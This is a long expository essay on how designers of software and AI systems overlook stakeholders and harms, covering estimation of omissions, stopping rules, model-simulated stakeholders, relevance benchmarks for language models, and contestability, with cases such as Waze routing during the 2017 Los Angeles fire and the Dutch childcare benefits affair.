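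These questions make the team consider what the software fails to do, which is easy to forget. But the team applies them only to what is in its diagram. The lodgers who rent a room without permission never send a request, so none of the four questions leads the team to them.

Designers can draw further questions from Slovic and colleagues' list of what experts overlook, which includes operators' mistakes, slow cumulative effects and people's reactions to safety measures. For example, levees make people feel safe enough to build on a flood plain, so when a flood does come, it causes more damage. The housing team could ask whether staff will stop reading requests once the software has ranked them.

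The same list describes a nuclear plant at Browns Ferry in Alabama with five emergency cooling systems. The designers meant them to be independent, but the control cables ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five. A second team is a useful check only if it avoids this kind of shared weakness. Two teams with the same briefing and training will probably miss the same things. The second team should get a description of the system's purpose and setting but not the first team's list, and its members should come from a different background.

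The fourth check is review by outsiders, some of whom should have no technical expertise. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, point out that experts may consider a narrow range of harms, and that laypeople can reveal everyday consequences experts overlook. Their method turns common sources of bias in AI into short stories about a particular setting, such as hiring. Human participants and a language model then identify which harms each group of stakeholders could suffer.

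Reviewers can't correct omissions in an agenda that the organisers have fixed. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, criticise impact assessments for relying on checklists of known impacts, which leave little room for unknown ones. They asked laypeople to propose who should act on the harms of generative AI in the news media, and how, and ended up with 228 distinct proposals. But they had chosen the ten types of harm themselves, so participants could add remedies but not harms.

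Neither project measured what share of a system's actual harms a check catches. *ECHO* records which harms people find plausible, and some of those may never happen. Researchers could measure this by giving teams the original plans of systems whose harms are now well documented and counting how many of those harms the teams find with each method. The researchers would need to choose systems that the teams hadn't heard of.

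### Estimating how much is missing

If two teams search independently, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many items both missed. Biologists use this method, called *capture and recapture*, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and later check what share of a new catch is marked.

Suppose one team lists 24 groups that the repairs software affects and another lists 20, with 15 groups on both lists. Together they have found 24 + 20 − 15 = 29 groups. The first team found 15 of the second team's 20, or three quarters. If it also found three quarters of all the groups there are, its 24 groups imply a total of 32:

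*estimated total = 24 × 20 ÷ 15 = 32*

That leaves three groups that neither team has found.

The estimate assumes that a group on one team's list is no more likely than any other to be on the other team's list. But some groups are so conspicuous that everybody finds them. Suppose 12 of the 15 shared groups are conspicuous ones, such as tenants and plumbers. The teams then found 12 and 8 less obvious groups, with 3 in common, so the estimate for those is 12 × 8 ÷ 3 = 32. Adding back the 12 conspicuous groups gives a total of 44, with 15 unseen instead of 3. If 14 of the shared groups are conspicuous, the same calculation gives a total of 74, but that estimate is unreliable because it depends on a single shared group.

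The estimate can also be too high. If one team looks at tenants and the other at contractors, their lists will overlap little even if together they have found everyone. The same happens if one team writes "lodgers" and the other "subtenants" and nobody notices that they mean the same people.

Groups that neither team could conceive of don't affect the calculation. Whether there were none or fifty, the teams would still have lists of 24 and 20 with 15 in common. The method is therefore better at revealing omissions than at ruling them out. If two teams assigned the same scope have only a few groups in common, they should keep looking, but a large overlap may only mean that they think alike.

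### When to stop

Researchers who interview people often stop at *saturation*, the point where further interviews produce no new themes. Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006), in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, analysed 60 interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria and found that 12 were enough to reach saturation. Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi (2017), in *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation*, found that nine interviews were enough to hear the range of issues in their study, but understanding those issues properly took 16 to 24.

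These numbers are for fairly similar people answering similar questions, and they don't apply to a search for unusual cases. If one tenant in 20 has a particular problem, a random sample of 12 tenants will include no one with it 54 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, the association would have to interview 59. The association would do better to apply the rule separately to tenants, staff and contractors, and to start again with each new kind of person that the interviewees mention.

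Saturation also takes no account of what is at stake. A designer can compare the cost of searching further with the harm it might prevent:

*Keep searching if the chance of finding an overlooked harm × the harm the team could then prevent > the cost of the search.*

Suppose five more interviews would cost €3,000, and the team sees a 5 per cent chance that they would reveal a problem costing tenants €50,000. The expected benefit is €2,500, which is less than the cost, so the team stops. But the fault-tree experiments suggest that the team's estimate is too low. When causes were left out of the tree, the three groups moved only 16 to 41 per cent of those causes' share to "other". If the real chance is 10 per cent, the interviews are worth €5,000 and the team should carry on. Nobody knows the right correction for a design project, but a team that narrowly decides to stop should probably do another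 round.

The comparison has to include harm to everyone, because the tenants live with the leaks even though the association pays for the interviews. It should include only harm that the team can still prevent. Even an excellent search is worth little once the contract is signed and the design is fixed, which is a good reason to search early.

Averaging costs and benefits in this way is reasonable when mistakes are reversible. The association can apologise for a late repair and change the ranking, but it can't undo a death from carbon monoxide poisoning. When the harm is irreversible, a team should have a stricter rule for stopping. For instance, it could require that two successive searches by different people turn up no new serious harm, and that someone outside the project agree to stop. The team can also keep dangerous cases out of the system by sending every request that mentions a boiler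 or a smell of gas straight to a person. That leaves fewer ways for an omission to cause a death, though a tenant with carbon monoxide poisoning may report only a headache.

The outsider matters because people who have worked on a project for years tend to be sure of it. When the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, a congressional committee blamed the engineers' unwarranted confidence that they had solved the problems that came up during construction. According to Slovic and colleagues, about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir was first filled, but engineers typically didn't calculate that probability. A team should also choose its stopping rule before it starts, because a team tired from searching is likely to choose a rule that lets it stop.

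### Recording what was left out

Every design leaves things out deliberately as well as by accident. The team should write down the deliberate exclusions with the reason for each one, who decided, and what would make it reconsider. The housing association's record could include these entries:

| Left out | Reason | Who decided | Reconsider if |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on the waiting list | The software ranks repairs only in occupied flats | Head of repairs | It starts ranking repairs in empty flats |
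| Rent arrears | A leak does the same damage whoever owes rent | The board, by a majority | The law requires it |
| Reports from lodgers | Relevant, but they could lose their rooms by reporting | Project manager | An advice charity agrees to pass on reports anonymously |

The record should distinguish between these reasons. The association considers arrears irrelevant, but it knows that the lodgers' leaks matter and hasn't found a safe way to hear about them. If it wrote "out of scope" for both, a manager who took over the project two years later might assume that somebody had looked into the lodgers' situation and found no problem.

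A team can record how it searched so that readers can see where it didn't look, even though the record can't list what nobody thought of. The record can include whom the team interviewed and in which languages, who refused, what the last few interviews added, and which stopping rule the team used. If the team interviewed tenants only in English and on weekday mornings, a reader can guess that it probably missed tenants who don't speak English or who work in the mornings.

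A team may have reasons to write less. Lawyers may worry that a list of known but unsolved problems will help someone sue the company, and a note about which flats have lodgers could get the lodgers evicted. The team can reduce the risk to lodgers by describing groups without identifying anyone in them. The lawyers' worry is harder to deal with, because the entries most likely to embarrass the company are often the ones that the team's successors and affected people most need to see.

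## Leaving judgements of relevance to AI models

A designer who worries about gaps in her lists of stakeholders and harms can ask a language model to suggest additions, and check them before acting on them. She can also build a model into the system and let it decide in each case what matters. A poor suggestion during design wastes some of her time, but a deployed model's judgement may affect someone before anybody has checked it.

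### Stakeholders that a model suggests

In StakeNet, the referral method for software projects, people name other people, who name others in turn. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) replace the people with a language model. Their software starts with five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, end-user and regulator. It prompts the model to answer as each role and list who else the AI system significantly affects, or who has influence over it. It merges roles that mean nearly the same thing and puts the same question to the new ones. It stops when no new roles appear or after a set number of rounds.

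The software then turns each role into an *agent*, a copy of the model instructed to answer from that role's point of view. The agents propose risks in rounds, and each agent receives the risks proposed by the agents that recommended it. The best results came from a *small-world* network, in which most links connect closely related roles and a few connect distant ones. Finally, the software ranks the risks by the position in the network of the agents that raised them. One ranking uses *betweenness*, which measures how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others. It is meant to favour roles such as a parent, who connects family life with schools and technology and so may see problems that specialists miss.

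Zhou and colleagues tested the software on a companion chatbot, which people use for company. Their benchmark was a set of 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had thought of in eight workshops, starting from a blank page. Five AI ethicists rated risks for novelty and for five other qualities, such as plausibility and severity, which together make up an overall score. On a scale from 1 to 5, with the betweenness ranking for all the networks, the results included these:

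| How the software produced its list | Overall score | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 3.29 | 2.32 |
| Simulated group without a network | 3.72 | 2.98 |
| Small-world network, five fixed roles | 3.19 | 2.36 |
| Small-world network, about 30 fixed roles | 3.73 | 3.12 |
| Random network, five roles and those they led to | 3.78 | 3.22 |
| Small-world network, five roles and those they led to | 3.99 | 3.48 |

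Most of the gain came from adding stakeholders. With only the five original roles, the small-world network did about as well as a single prompt. Letting those roles suggest additional ones raised novelty by 1.12 points, while replacing a random network with a small-world one raised it by 0.26.

These scores can't show that the software finds what people miss, because Zhou and colleagues matched the software's risks to the practitioners' and evaluated only the matches. This excluded any risk that no practitioner had thought of, although such risks would be the best reason to use the software. One of the risks rated most novel, from a simulated parent, was that users might rely on the chatbot so much that their real social lives suffer. Earlier research had already described that harm, as the paper acknowledges. The software also missed 56 per cent of the practitioners' risks, since only 108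 of the 244 matched anything it produced.

In a second test, 40 young chatbot users, most of them from non-Western backgrounds, worked in 11 teams. Each team read a report listing some risks and then drew a *futures wheel*, writing down the chatbot's immediate consequences, then what each of those could lead to, and so on. The five teams given risks from the practitioners went on to name 15.6 risks on average, compared with 21.1 for the six teams given risks from the simulation. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the difference came entirely from later ones.

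This is better evidence, because it concerns what people go on to think of. But with only 11 teams, a few talkative ones could account for much of the gap. The practitioners' report also had entries as vague as "Possibilities of scams", while the simulation's were mostly concrete, such as that the chatbot might miss signs that a user is in danger. No team started from a list by a single model, so it isn't clear that the simulated network made the difference. And no team wrote its own list before reading the report, although the experiments on listing objectives suggest that doing so is better.

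Tantalaki and colleagues gave the model less to do, using it to suggest stakeholders but deciding themselves which ones to keep. They showed GPT-4 a list of stakeholders for a loan decision and asked it for similar lists for medical diagnosis and hiring. It produced many roles, which they cut to four for each field, partly for practical reasons. For diagnosis they kept patients, marginalised patient groups, developers and the healthcare institution. They did not list doctors separately, although doctors have to act on the diagnosis.

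The model also answered the questions about the method's 40 short stories, alongside 251 students, most of them in technical subjects. Tantalaki and colleagues pooled all the answers, so the results don't show whether the model identifies the same harms as people do. Each story received about 16 answers, so the model's single answer would rarely have changed the outcome. The researchers had no record of actual harms to compare the answers with, so they tested whether the answers varied with the type of bias in the story. The answers did vary in five of the eight combinations of field and stakeholder at a lenient significance threshold of 10 per cent, but only one would have passed the usual 5 per cent.

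### Whether simulated people can stand in for real ones

A simulated plumber is based on what people have written about plumbers, while the housing association's own plumber has been inside the flats and knows that some tenants have lodgers. A model might well help the association identify unauthorised subtenants as a group to consider, but the association can't learn from it whether any live in its buildings or what they are afraid of.

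Simulated stakeholders may also oversimplify the groups they represent. Zhou and colleagues warn of "algorithmic caricatures" of marginalised communities, because language models pick up biases from their training text. They cite research on stereotypes in language models, and studies in which using such models led to more ideas but less variety. The same problem may appear in the reports they gave the teams. The practitioners' report mentions that a companion chatbot might exclude users with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and that its training might leave out minority cultures. The closest entry in the simulation's report is that the chatbot might give unfair advice to "some groups". This is weak evidence, because both reports contain only a sample of the risks, but a risk is much more useful to a designer when the report names the group affected.

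To reduce stereotyping, Zhou and colleagues told the agents to look for risks that might uniquely affect their own group, and told those summarising each round to keep dissenting views, but they haven't yet tested whether this works. Their main response is to limit how the simulation is used. They say organisations should run it before a workshop with real people, and never submit its output to auditors or regulators in place of evidence from stakeholders. The simulation can also help organisations decide whom to invite. If a simulated mental health advocate raises many serious risks, the organisation has a reason to spend money on recruiting a real one.

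This restriction is sensible, but an organisation that is reluctant to consult people may stop after the simulation, which is cheaper than a real consultation and includes no one who could complain publicly. In Kallina and colleagues' survey, most practitioners who expected their system to affect the general public had not involved members of the public.

Designers should also read the whole list, not just the top. Suppose the simulated plumber is the only agent that names lodgers, and the lodgers name nobody new. The lodgers then have a single link, so they never lie on a path between two other agents. Their betweenness is therefore zero, and any risk that only they raise goes to the bottom of the list. A risk can rank higher when several agents raise it, but because all the agents run on the same model, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between people who do different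 jobs.

### Rules and judgement in a deployed model

A designer who lets a model use its judgement doesn't have to foresee every case. The housing association's rule for requests that mention a boiler or a smell of gas would miss a tenant who writes only that the whole family has had headaches since the weather turned cold and feels better outdoors. A language model might recognise these signs of carbon monoxide poisoning, because many people have written about them.

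Heylighen's point that we can't write down all our values also supports relying on judgement. He accepts that AI may one day make better decisions than people, but only if we give up programming values into it explicitly. He thinks the remaining challenge is to make sure that language models intelligently apply the ethical values they have learned.

Rules have advantages too. The association can test a rule on last year's requests and know what it will do next year, and a tenant can find out whether staff followed it. A model may treat two similar requests differently, and tenants who write persuasively may get their repairs done first.

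AI companies combine rules with judgement. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude generally favours judgement, on the grounds that rules often fail to cover a situation and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly. But it also says that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, and it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on an order of authority, in which OpenAI's rules come before the instructions of businesses that build on its models, and those come before the instructions of users. Some of OpenAI's rules are fixed, while others are defaults that businesses or users can change.

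With either approach, people decide a lot before the model handles any cases, including what it must never do and whose instructions it follows. The association also decides what information the model gets. If the software passes on only the text of a request, the model can't consider a photograph of the mould or four earlier complaints about the same wall. If the model can't write back to the tenant, it can't ask whether there is a baby in the room, even if it would recognise that it should ask.

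Giving the model more information isn't always better. If it can see each tenant's rent account, it may let arrears influence the ranking, although the board decided that they don't count. The association can tell the model to ignore the account, but leaving it out would be safer.

### Testing whether models notice what matters

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) turns the frame problem into a test that a model can take in one conversation. The model plays a guide in a city where ten things are going on, including late trains, a block of flats that could collapse at any moment, a shopping centre giving away ice cream and mimosa in bloom. A user wants to go to the library, and the model has to identify which facts affect the route and which it can ignore. The model is then told that the path near the café is closed and that the user also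 wants to take a train to a museum.

Each model took the test five times, with a maximum score of 60 each time. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. None of the small open models averaged more than 28. Oka concludes that some models are beginning to be able to answer the problem.

The scores aren't very reliable, because Oka had GPT-4o mark all the answers, including its own. The test is also much easier than the frame problem, because somebody has already reduced the city to ten facts and told the model that some of them don't matter. Dennett's robot R2D1 ran out of time because it had thousands of implications to ignore, but it could have dealt with ten. The prompt includes no map, so there is no correct route to compare the answers with. The marking criteria are all about planning the route and explaining it clearly,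 and none gives credit specifically for asking whether anyone has evacuated the block of flats.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether models can identify morally relevant details on their own. They point out that people who write moral test cases usually do this for the model, by leaving out irrelevant details such as the weather and the furniture and by using words like "steal" and "lie" that signal the moral issue.

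In the first of two experiments, six models and a group of lay people responded to 12 cases from published collections. They had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why each mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else they would need to know. Nearly 600 assessors then compared the answers in pairs. The second experiment used 12 new cases based on unpublished stories, with the loaded language removed and irrelevant details mixed in, and also included answers from professional philosophers.

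Kilov and colleagues report the results as log-odds. Converted into percentages, these give the estimated chance that an assessor would prefer the model to the lay person at identifying the relevant features, where 50 per cent means that they were equally good:

| Model | Ready-made cases | Cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| OpenAI o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
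| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Four models did better than the lay people on the ready-made cases. On the new cases, no model did better and three did worse. Once the models had named some features, they were about as good as people at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion. Gemini 1.5 Flash was better than people at identifying what further information it needed.

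The differences are modest, although Kilov and colleagues call the result a striking reversal. Even the weakest model would have won about two in five comparisons against a lay answer that the researchers had picked as the best of several. The irrelevant details may not explain the whole change, because the models may have seen the published cases during training, and the new cases also lacked the loaded words. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, had also rewritten the new cases, which may have helped it.

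The assessors' reliability is another weakness. They rated the philosophers no higher than the lay people, which may mean that philosophers are no better at noticing what matters, or that the assessors couldn't tell the difference. In the second experiment, an average of 73 per cent of assessors agreed with the majority on a comparison, while random choices would have produced about 64 per cent. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style may also have swayed the assessors.

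Both studies appeared in June 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models, so the scores are a poor guide to what a model of late 2026 would notice. The gap in scores between the two kinds of case is more likely to remain useful, because it gives readers a reason to distrust a high score on cases that somebody has tidied up beforehand.

### Has training solved the problem or moved it?

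An optimist could say that broad training has largely solved the frame problem in practice. The better models in Oka's test gave sensible answers without a list of what affects a walk to the library. This fits Heylighen's view that models learn a sense of relevance from their training text. Unlike R2D1, a language model also doesn't have to derive and dismiss every implication before answering.

A sceptic could reply that training has only moved the choice of what is relevant. The designer used to make that choice when she wrote her list, but now it depends on what people have written and on *raters*, who compare a model's answers so that developers can train it to give more of the kind the raters prefer. If raters seldom think of lodgers, they won't mark an answer down for leaving them out.

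The optimist is probably right about the kind of problem that defeated the robots. Models rarely need to be told that a bomb on a wagon moves with the wagon. But the sceptic is closer to the truth about the relevancy problem as a whole, because it also includes facts that only a few people know and considerations that most people overlook. For example, thousands of people have described the headaches that carbon monoxide causes, but hardly anyone has written about what this association does to lodgers who report a leak.

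Better tests could show how far each of them is right. Researchers first need to know whether a model responds to the relevant facts or only to the way a case is worded. *Moral competence* is the ability to reach acceptable answers for the right reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports a warning from Haas and colleagues about a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), citing the same work, adds that competence involves dealing with many considerations at once, including morally irrelevant ones. Some evidence of the problem comes from a 2022 study, cited by Kilov and colleagues, in which Albrecht and colleagues could reverse models' moral verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content.

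Researchers could test this with pairs of cases that differ in a single fact, like those in Kwisthout's proof. They could take a repair request and change one fact that ought to matter, such as whether the family feels better outdoors, and separately change one that ought not to, such as the colour of the boiler. A model passes if its ranking changes in the first pair and stays the same in the second. Both pairs are needed because a model that reacts to every change would still pass the first.

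Even if a model passes, its judgements of relevance could reflect those of a narrow group of people. To check, developers could train two copies of the model with different raters, such as office workers for one and tenants of social housing for the other. If the copies then pick out different facts from the same requests, the raters have influenced what the model treats as relevant. If the copies pick out the same facts, the raters matter less, though both copies could still share gaps that come from the training text.

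Researchers could look for those gaps by testing whether a model recognises hazards that people often write about more reliably than hazards known mainly to tenants and caseworkers. Suppose it recognises 95 of 100 well-known hazards when a request hints at them, but only 40 of 100 obscure ones. That would support the sceptic, unless the obscure hazards were harder to recognise. To check this, the researchers should give the same requests to experienced staff from another housing association. If the staff recognise 80 of the obscure hazards, the model lacks knowledge that people in the field have but seldom write down. If they also recognise only 40, the hints aren't enough for anyone without local knowledge, and the association would have to ask its own tenants.

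## Correcting the design after deployment

Once tenants see how a designer's software affects their repairs, they can point out some of what she missed. Kuilman and colleagues therefore propose making AI systems contestable throughout their life, so that a justified objection changes the system as well as the decision.

### From an objection to a redesign

The procedure has four steps:

1. Somebody reports a conflict between what the system does and what people need. A monitor can also raise the alarm, for instance when users' interests drift away from the data the model learned from.
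2. People deliberate about the conflict. They discuss what the system should take into account and optimise, and where stakeholders disagree.
3. The designer changes the context, the goal or the salience.
4. She records the reason, so that her successors know why the system has its present goal and why someone added or removed a feature.

She may have to try more than one change, replace the whole system, or admit that no design can accommodate the objection.

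Kuilman and colleagues compare this to the political scientist Charles Lindblom's account of policymaking, in which governments proceed in small steps because their aims and circumstances keep changing. They want designers to learn the procedure as a practice, like good coding habits. They argue that a full theory of relevance would have omissions of its own.

They let software flag problems but not decide how to respond. An automated process would need a test of which objections matter, and whoever wrote that test would face the frame problem again. Dobbe and colleagues' definition of dissent as feedback that lies outside the distribution of earlier inputs supports this limit. Software that had learned from past complaints would probably misfile new complaints that least resemble them, and those may be the ones that reveal an omission.

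Designers have limited knowledge too, so this argument doesn't show that they will judge well. But a designer can phone the person who complained, ask what she meant and create a new category. Software can still help by grouping thousands of similar complaints, as long as a person reads a sample of those it sets aside.

### Drivers sent towards a wildfire

Kuilman and colleagues don't take their wildfire example through these steps, but press reports give enough detail to do so.

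In December 2017 a fire closed Interstate 405 in Los Angeles. Mashable's *LAPD says navigation apps steered people to neighborhoods on fire* (2017) explains that navigation apps direct drivers to roads with few cars, and some roads were clear because of the fire. USA Today's *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017) reports that Google's Waze app directed one of the newspaper's reporters into the Bel Air neighbourhood, where a police officer was stopping cars because the road led to the fire.

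People noticed the conflict quickly. Drivers complained on Twitter, and officials at roadblocks had to turn back cars that the apps had sent, according to Slate's *Can You Trust Navigation Apps During a Major Emergency?* (2017). A monitor that tracked only how freely traffic was moving might have missed the conflict, because the evacuated streets would have looked ideal.

The people deliberating would need to include drivers, residents trying to leave, firefighters and the city's transport department. They could locate the fault in any of the three parts:

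| Part | Possible fault | Possible change | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The app has no data on the fire | Add road closures and evacuation zones | The fire spreads faster than the data |
| Goal | The app minimises travel time | Prefer a longer route that avoids the zone | Firefighters need to drive into the zone |
| Salience | An evacuated street looks like a quiet one | Treat a sudden drop in traffic near a closure as a warning | The app avoids streets that are empty for harmless reasons |

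Google already had a web map showing where the fires had spread, but USA Today found no mention of the fires in Google's navigation app. Dennett's robot R1 made a similar mistake when it pulled a wagon out of a room to save its battery. It knew a bomb was also on the wagon, but didn't realize that pulling the wagon out would bring the bomb too.

Waze first changed the context, working with the city to mark about 110 road segments as closed by the next day. It has since changed the goal as well. Its help page now says that it routes drivers around evacuation zones it knows about in advance, even if the journey takes longer. Firefighters can still pick the direct route from the list of alternatives. If the authorities declare a zone during the crisis, the app may send people through it until the map is up to date. It is unclear whether the 2017 complaints prompted the evacuation-zone feature.

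Waze lists only New York City, Virginia Beach and three south-eastern states as current sites for the pilot of zones known in advance. According to Waze's *Building Resilient Communities*, the company reported closures on about 5,000 road segments and shared 195 evacuation zones during the later Greater Los Angeles wildfires, and about 17,100 drivers viewed the zones. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many drivers avoided a fire as a result.

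The last step is to record the change and the reason for it. Waze's developers could write that an evacuation order takes priority over travel time because of the routes Waze gave in December 2017, and that firefighters must be able to override the detour. Without this note, an engineer trying to shorten journeys a few years later might remove the detours.

### What people need in order to object

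Alfrink (2024), in *Contestable Artificial Intelligence*, worked out what contestability requires in practice, drawing on 19 publications and on projects with the city of Amsterdam. In 2022 he also showed 17 of the city's civil servants a two-minute film about an imaginary camera car that detects rubbish. In the film, residents object to the system and the city changes it.

To contest a decision, an affected person first has to know that the system made it and that she can contest it. She also needs an explanation, but the usual kind may not help her contest the decision. Researchers distinguish contesting a decision from *recourse*, which means finding out how to get a better result next time. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) says that a person seeking recourse accepts the decision as correct, while a person contesting it thinks it is wrong. For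 example, the housing association might tell a tenant that her repair would have ranked higher if she had mentioned a leak. That would help with her next request, but to contest the ranking she would need to know that the software had recorded her flat as empty.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) therefore calls for information that counts as compelling evidence for revoking a decision. This aim is narrower than that of Kuilman and colleagues. A tenant who proves that her flat is occupied gets her own ranking corrected, but the association might not look for other flats with the same error.

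An explanation is also of little use to someone who can't act on it. Alfrink studied a screen that told electric car drivers why a public charging point was charging at a certain speed. The project's experts expected the explanations to let drivers judge whether the system was fair. But the drivers mostly found them a burden, and questioned their relevance if they couldn't override the system.

People also need somewhere to take an objection. Amsterdam has a central phone number for questions about anything, and several officials preferred this to a separate contact point for digital matters, because residents can't be expected to know whether an algorithm was involved. For formal disputes, residents can complain, file an objection, go to the ombudsperson and finally appeal to a judge. Officials told Alfrink that these procedures can be costly and stressful and still rely heavily on paper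 mail. Less formal routes get little attention. In *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), an interview study on AI in the public sector, most interviewees knew of ways to contest a decision in court but not outside it.

Whoever receives an objection must have the authority to change the system's decision and more information than the system used. Otherwise, they can only confirm the decision.

The last requirement is a way for individual complaints to lead to redesign. Amsterdam's parking enforcement shows how this can work. The city's camera cars read number plates and check whether the driver has paid. The city learned only after deploying the cars that some unpaid stops deserve an exemption, such as stops to unload at the kerb. It then had parking inspectors check photographs before issuing a fine, and built a website where drivers can see the images and file an objection. In Kuilman and colleagues'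 terms, the city widened the context to include why a car had stopped.

Alfrink describes five routes by which residents can influence a public AI system. They can appeal against a decision, take part in developing the system, or take part in making the policy behind it. In the other two routes, developers or policy-makers look for patterns across many appeals. He found that Amsterdam concentrated on individual appeals and participation in development. Staff who supervised a system could report its flaws directly to developers, but residents couldn't. One official thought that ten complaints about the same thing should make the city ask whether something was wrong.

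Contracts can also block this route. When the city buys a service from a company, the contract typically runs for three years, and officials said they couldn't add new requirements, such as more transparency, before the next tender. Responding also requires staff, and one official compared it to handling freedom of information requests, where staff were two years behind.

### Why a good design goes out of date

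A design that was right at first may need correction when its users or surroundings change. The housing association's software may correctly give lift repairs a low priority while the tenants are young families, but those repairs become more urgent if the association takes over a block for elderly tenants.

People's values can change too. Van de Poel proposed a classification of such changes in *Design for value change* (2018), and Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, give an example of each type:

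| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability, in response to environmental problems |
| A value becomes relevant to a technology | Health, after studies of the noise from wind turbines |
| Priorities shift | Car designers now pay more attention to cyclists and pedestrians |
| A value takes on a new meaning | People now think of privacy more as control over data than as a room of one's own |
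| The requirements change | The EU outlawed battery cages for hens |

The wind turbines are a pure case of the relevancy problem because health mattered before anyone built them, but designers didn't know it was relevant to their work.

Sometimes the technology itself changes which values matter. Many people at first thought social media companies should leave posts largely unregulated to protect free speech. As false news and political polarisation spread on these platforms, truth and the prevention of harm began to guide decisions about which posts to allow. People who met someone wearing Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in camera, felt it intruded on their privacy even when it wasn't recording. Designers who thought of privacy only as control over data would have missed this, and people may not have known they would feel this way until they met someone wearing the glasses.

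But a designer shouldn't follow every change in opinion, just as she shouldn't accept every value people express. If tenants stop complaining about a camera in the stairwell, they may have learned that it does no harm, or they may have given up. Someone has to find out which before treating their silence as consent.

Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend monitoring values for as long as a product is in use and making designs easier to change. Designers can make a product adaptable, like an app with settings, or flexible in use, like a thermostat that people can also adjust by hand. They can also aim for *value robustness*, meaning that a design stays good enough if people later rank or interpret the values differently. Van Der Weij and colleagues suggest achieving this by choosing the design with the best average score across several possible sets of values.

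Choosing the design with the highest average score can produce one that isn't good enough under every set of values. Suppose one design scores 10, 9 and 2 out of 10 under three sets of values, and another scores 7, 7 and 6. The first has the higher average, 7.0 against 6.7, but it fails badly if the third set turns out to be the right one. A designer who wants a design that is good enough in every case should also set a minimum score.

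### When nobody objects

Contestation can't reveal an omission if nobody complains about it, and the people affected may not know that they are. For example, a resident of a quiet street sees more cars but can't tell that an app sent them, and she receives no decision that she could appeal.

Even people who know about a decision against them usually do not appeal. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023*, by the US health policy research organisation KFF (2025), reports that these private insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of the refusals. The insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of those they reconsidered, or about 10 of every 100 refusals overall.

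This is only indirect evidence about AI, because staff as well as software make these decisions. The other 88 refusals may also have been sounder, since people with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal. But an insurer that judged its system by the number of appeals would greatly overestimate how well it worked.

The people who do complain aren't a fair sample either. Officials in Amsterdam told Alfrink about *reporting inequality*. Residents of affluent neighbourhoods report rubbish in the street more often, so they get better service than the city considers fair. The city tried automatic detection partly to correct this. If it then adjusted the system whenever someone complained, the same residents could regain their advantage.

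The complaint form can also exclude relevant facts. During the 2017 fire, a Waze user wrote on Twitter that the motorway was closed but the app wouldn't let him mark it as closed because he wasn't in the area. The restriction probably keeps out false reports in normal times, but in a fire it means the app accepts warnings only from people already near the danger.

Organisations can reduce these problems by accepting complaints in free text and from groups acting for others, and by regularly counting the complaints that fit no category. They can also inspect a random sample of cases where nobody complained. An inspector who visits 50 flats at random may find a leak in a lodger's room that no tenant has reported, although the lodger may still be afraid to talk to the inspector.

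### When objections change nothing

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, parents objected to repayment demands and lost. The tax authority often demanded back a whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because a parent had made an administrative error or hadn't paid a small part of the childcare costs herself. In 2017 the National Ombudsman concluded in *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play") that the authority had treated 232 families too harshly. A legal adviser inside the authority recommended compensation that year, but the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

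A parent could show that she had paid nearly all of the costs, but under this reading of the law it made no difference. She was notified of the decision and could object and go before a judge, but no one with authority considered her reason relevant. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, civil servants, parliament and the courts in its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), and the government resigned the following month.

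The authority had also used a model to select applications for checks. Correcting the model wouldn't have been enough, because officials would still have demanded the whole sum from anyone it selected. The parents needed the last of Alfrink's five routes, in which policy-makers notice a pattern in the appeals and change the policy.

The affair illustrates the most serious criticism of Kuilman and colleagues' proposal, which is that the designer has to decide which objections are relevant, the same kind of judgement she got wrong in the first place. One reply is that contestation makes this judgement easier. In Bond and colleagues' experiments, people failed to think of many objectives that they recognised as important once they saw them. Likewise, a designer who would never have thought of lodgers may see that they matter as soon as an advice charity writes to her about them.

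This reply assumes she is willing to be persuaded. If she or her employer isn't, the organisation needs outside pressure. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a duty to respond to substantial points, and a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes. A journalist could then see from the register that hundreds of parents had made the same argument and that no rule had changed. The article warns that when appeals lack real safeguards, people learn that the process is just for show.

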